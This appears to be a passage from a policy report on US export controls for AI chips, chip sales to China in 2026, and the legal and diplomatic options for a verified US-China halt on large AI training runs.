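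Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which put it just under the limit. DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped relying on connection speed and based the limit on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, and the main limit is 4,800. In December 2024 BIS extended the export controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips.

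Joe Biden's administration went much further in its last days in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and put some closed model weights on the control list. Close allies could buy freely, while most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s each over about three years. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

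The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS formally removed most of it, including the classification for model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A president who wanted to control weights would now have to issue a new rule. But BIS kept the part that applies its chip controls to foreign-made chips going anywhere in the world.

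### How US law covers a chip made in Taiwan

Most leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would not apply to them. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

Suppose a company in Singapore designs a chip as fast as an H100, using American design software. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, partly with American machines, and the designer wants to sell it to Alibaba in China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an export lawyer would work through these steps:

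1. Check how the company made the chip. The rule can apply if the chip is a direct product of listed software or technology that is subject to US controls. It can also apply if the factory uses an essential machine that is itself a product of listed American technology. This chip qualifies on both grounds.
2. Check what the chip can do. Its TPP is far above 4,800, so it falls within the controlled class.
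3. Check where it is going. The rule used to apply only to certain countries and to companies with Chinese or similar parents. It now applies to every destination, so the chip is under US jurisdiction.
4. Check whether this particular sale needs a licence. A sale to a Japanese company in Japan normally would not, but a sale to Alibaba does.
5. Predict the answer. BIS would presumably refuse, because it relaxed its policy in January 2026 only for chips exported from the United States. Chips shipped to China from elsewhere still face a presumption of denial.

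The Singaporean designer might ignore American law, but TSMC would not, because its factories depend on American machines, software and spare parts.

### Blacklists, staff and money

The Entity List names foreign organisations that the government believes are acting against American security or foreign policy. A supplier normally needs a licence to send them anything covered by the EAR, including ordinary products. For some listed companies, the foreign direct product rule applies even to weak chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security first developed this method for Huawei, then used it against 28 Chinese organisations in October 2022.

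Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, when it was called Zhipu. It has kept training models, and they are only about half a year behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. The list also restricts only what suppliers send to a company, not what the company releases, so Americans can still download Z.ai's models.

A separate rule, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (15 C.F.R. 744.6), limits what Americans can do for foreign projects. They need a licence for any work they know may help Chinese military intelligence, or help certain countries make nuclear weapons or missiles. For chemical and biological weapons, the restriction applies everywhere. BIS also requires a licence to supply or service certain equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories, but exempts Americans who work for companies from the United States and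 close allies.

The rule does not mention training AI models. An American researcher could generally take a job at a commercial laboratory in Beijing unless they knew that the work might help one of the listed users. BIS could try to change this by notice, since it brought chipmaking under the rule by declaring that such work "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. That claim would be harder to make about work on a general-purpose model.

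A president could also use IEEPA to sanction a foreign laboratory. Banks would freeze any assets it had in the United States, and Americans could no longer do business with it. Sanctions would hurt a company that sells subscriptions abroad or depends on foreign banks much more than one that pays for its chips and staff in yuan. IEEPA's exemption for information might also still let Americans download a sanctioned laboratory's published weights.

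Limits on investment have a similar weakness. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop models using more than 10^25 operations. Congress wrote the programme into law that December. But the rules exempt most publicly traded shares. DeepSeek also grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and did not need American money.

### Chip sales to China in late 2026

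The Trump administration has partly reopened the chip trade with China. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the best. The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), replaced the presumption that license applications would be denied with case-by-case review. Exporters must show that the sales would not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American users.

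By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved licences to sell 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Sellers had asked for more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, although the Pentagon has identified the company as having ties to the Chinese military.

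Far fewer chips have arrived. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, leaving about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

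These quantities make a big difference to training. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at the relevant arithmetic, so each can do roughly 4×10^14 useful operations a second:

- With 10,000 chips, a run would take about 290 days to pass 10^26 operations.
- With 150,000 chips, it would take about 19 days.
- With 600,000 chips, it would take about five days.

Chinese companies also have older Nvidia chips, Chinese chips and rented chips, so they may still be able to train large models despite the first figure. But for now Beijing seems to be doing more than Washington to keep H200s out of Chinese data centres.

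### Rented chips and a training cap abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could often rent them elsewhere. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* describes how the Singapore-based company Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold computing time to Chinese technology companies.

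The rule of 19 November targets this business. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

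Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. In 90 days, that many chips could perform 2.4×10^24 operations, about a fortieth of the sample order's limit of 10^26. A Chinese customer might still rent from several unconnected data centres, but assembling enough chips for a training run above the limit would be difficult.

A president could adapt this rule to support a halt. It currently depends on who the customer is, but BIS could write another based on what the chips are used for, requiring a licence before anyone outside the United States used American-controlled chips for a training run above 10^26 operations. Such a rule would help stop American developers from escaping a domestic halt by moving their training overseas. It might also cover chips already abroad, because export law treats a change of purpose within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer", though operators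 would dispute whether starting another training run was a change of purpose.

This would give the president a firmer legal basis for capping training in Malaysia than in Texas. It would also anger allies, because the US would be restricting their companies while its power to restrict American companies was in doubt.

The president might also have to overcome resistance inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security disclosed in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as evidence that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

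### What the controls cannot stop

China already has enough chips to train strong models. BIS can refuse new shipments, but it can't recover chips in Chinese data centres or see how they are used. Smuggling adds to the supply. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that smugglers had exported or tried to export. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no financial or shipping records, which would make them hard to find if governments later agreed to count them.

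China also makes its own AI chips, though they are slower. In its 2025 roadmap, Huawei planned for its main 2026 chip to have about half the H200's speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and for a chip to match the H200 in late 2027, more than three years after Nvidia began shipping it. A developer can partly compensate by connecting more chips and using more electricity. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Laboratories in China can ignore this guidance, though it might deter users elsewhere, such as a bank in Dubai.

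The bigger obstacle for Huawei is manufacturing. The best chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Japan supplies other essential equipment and chemicals, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan makes the chips. Because so few companies are involved, Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than chips already sold.

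The same concentration makes the United States dependent on its allies. The US government can threaten a Dutch or Korean company through the foreign direct product rule, but it prefers that their governments impose matching controls. Its December 2024 equipment rule exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own. If a president used the foreign direct product rule to impose a training cap that allies opposed, their companies would have a reason to remove American parts from their machines.

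Export controls cannot recall a model that a developer has already published. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the open model Kimi K3 in July 2026. British and American government testers compared its hacking ability with that of leading closed models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

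A harder test used 41 recent flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same results. Chinese developers were clearly behind, but Kimi K3 could already break into a weakly defended network by itself.

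### What a president can promise China

Export controls cannot stop Chinese AI training, so a lasting halt would need China's agreement. A president can negotiate that agreement alone, but its form determines whom it binds.

| Form | Who must approve it | What it could do for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | The president | Announce matching halts, with no legal duty to continue |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, within the president's own powers | Bind the United States internationally, but not give the president new power over American developers |
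| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority of both houses | Bind the country and give officials power over developers |
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate | Bind the country, but probably need a further statute to bind developers |

The Supreme Court has let presidents carry out executive agreements domestically when existing law supported them. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), it upheld the president's cancellation of court orders against Iranian assets and suspension of Americans' claims under the agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis. The Court relied partly on IEEPA for the assets and on Congress's long acceptance of similar settlements for the claims. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it refused to let George W. Bush turn an international obligation into law that bound state courts, because Congress had not acted. So a president who promised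 Xi that OpenAI would stop training would still need a domestic statute to make the company stop.

Presidents can promise much more about exports. The Export Control Reform Act gives them wide discretion over licences, so they could offer to let China buy more chips or take companies off the Entity List without a vote in Congress. They could also halt the government's own training runs. But a 1961 arms control law, as amended, requires a treaty or new legislation for some commitments to limit American armaments in a "militarily significant manner". This requirement could constrain a deal that covered models built for the armed forces.

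A president could invite foreign inspectors into government data centres, and a company could agree to admit them to its own. Forcing Google to admit Chinese inspectors would almost certainly require legislation similar to the statute Congress passed in 1998, after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. That statute let international inspectors into private chemical plants and provided for warrants if owners refused.

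The US and Chinese governments are already discussing AI safety, but not a halt. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

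None of these reported commitments limits training. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The two countries' dispute over chips is also unresolved.

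### What a treaty might contain

The draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter than the sample order. It would cap runs at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the sample order's limit, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China would lead an executive council, which other powerful countries could join. Inspectors would start with physical access to the chips and later rely on tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips.

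The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so an agreement between them would cover most of the immediate problem. Scher and colleagues still want worldwide enforcement because they think a third country could catch up within a couple of years. They would offer cooperative countries access to AI infrastructure and sanction others.

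They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and that under it the United States would give up its lead and risk exposing secrets during inspections. Their draft also includes the possibility of disrupting a dangerous project if other pressure fails. Whether a president could sabotage or bomb a foreign data centre is a question of war powers that none of the economic statutes settles.

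### Making a halt credible

China would have little reason to match an American halt that it could not verify, and satellite images would not be enough to verify one. The sample order lets companies keep serving existing models, so their chips would stay in use whether or not development had stopped.

Officials could publish a list of large data centres, require developers to keep training records and let an agreed group of inspectors examine them. This would reveal some trade secrets, and the inspectors would need to be confident that nobody had hidden chips elsewhere. As a cruder last resort, Barnett suggests switching off or disconnecting chips and letting inspectors from the rival country confirm it. That would be much more convincing, but it would stop ordinary use of AI, which the sample order allows. A president would need even broader domestic powers to order such a shutdown.

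The legal weakness of a domestic halt would also matter to China, whose officials follow American court cases and would put less trust in a promise to halt that a judge might soon suspend. Approval by Congress would make the promise more credible. So would a clause that extended the halt only if China started a comparable one by a fixed date, because China would then have something to lose by waiting.

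John F. Kennedy used a similar approach for nuclear weapons. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test them in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months, the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. An earlier informal moratorium had ended in 1961, when the Soviets resumed testing with little warning. Nobody can yet detect an AI training run from far away, as both countries could with atmospheric explosions.

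### Would a US-only halt give China the lead?

Opponents of a halt argue that it would only let China build dangerous AI first. Scher and colleagues, who want a global halt, accept much of this argument. They estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. Epoch AI's more recent estimate for cyber capabilities is close to that.

A single 90-day halt would probably not end the United States' lead. If Chinese developers kept their current pace and American developers made no progress, the gap would shrink from about six months to three. It might shrink less, because the sample order allows American research to continue and Chinese developers, who learn partly by copying American models, would have fewer new ones to copy. But renewing the order once could eliminate the lead, and a year-long halt would probably put China ahead unless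 something else slowed Chinese developers.

Supporters answer that chip controls could give the United States leverage. It could hold back its own developers while limiting China's access to computing power, then offer to relax the controls in return for verified limits on Chinese training. China would gain chips and some protection from an American breakthrough. Each country would also have evidence that the other was willing to give something up.

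The offer might be less attractive than it sounds. Beijing has turned away hundreds of thousands of H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell, so it may not concede much for more of them. Better chips or chipmaking machines would be more tempting, but a later president could not take them back if the agreement collapsed. Beijing might also suspect that a halt combined with chip controls was meant to keep China permanently in second place.

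In negotiating an AI agreement with China, a president could offer access to chips in monitored data centres outside the country, which American officials could cut off if Beijing broke the agreement. But China would then need American permission to use the chips, and it is trying to avoid that dependence. A short American halt could still give negotiators time to find out what terms Beijing would accept, and the president could end the halt if Beijing would accept none.
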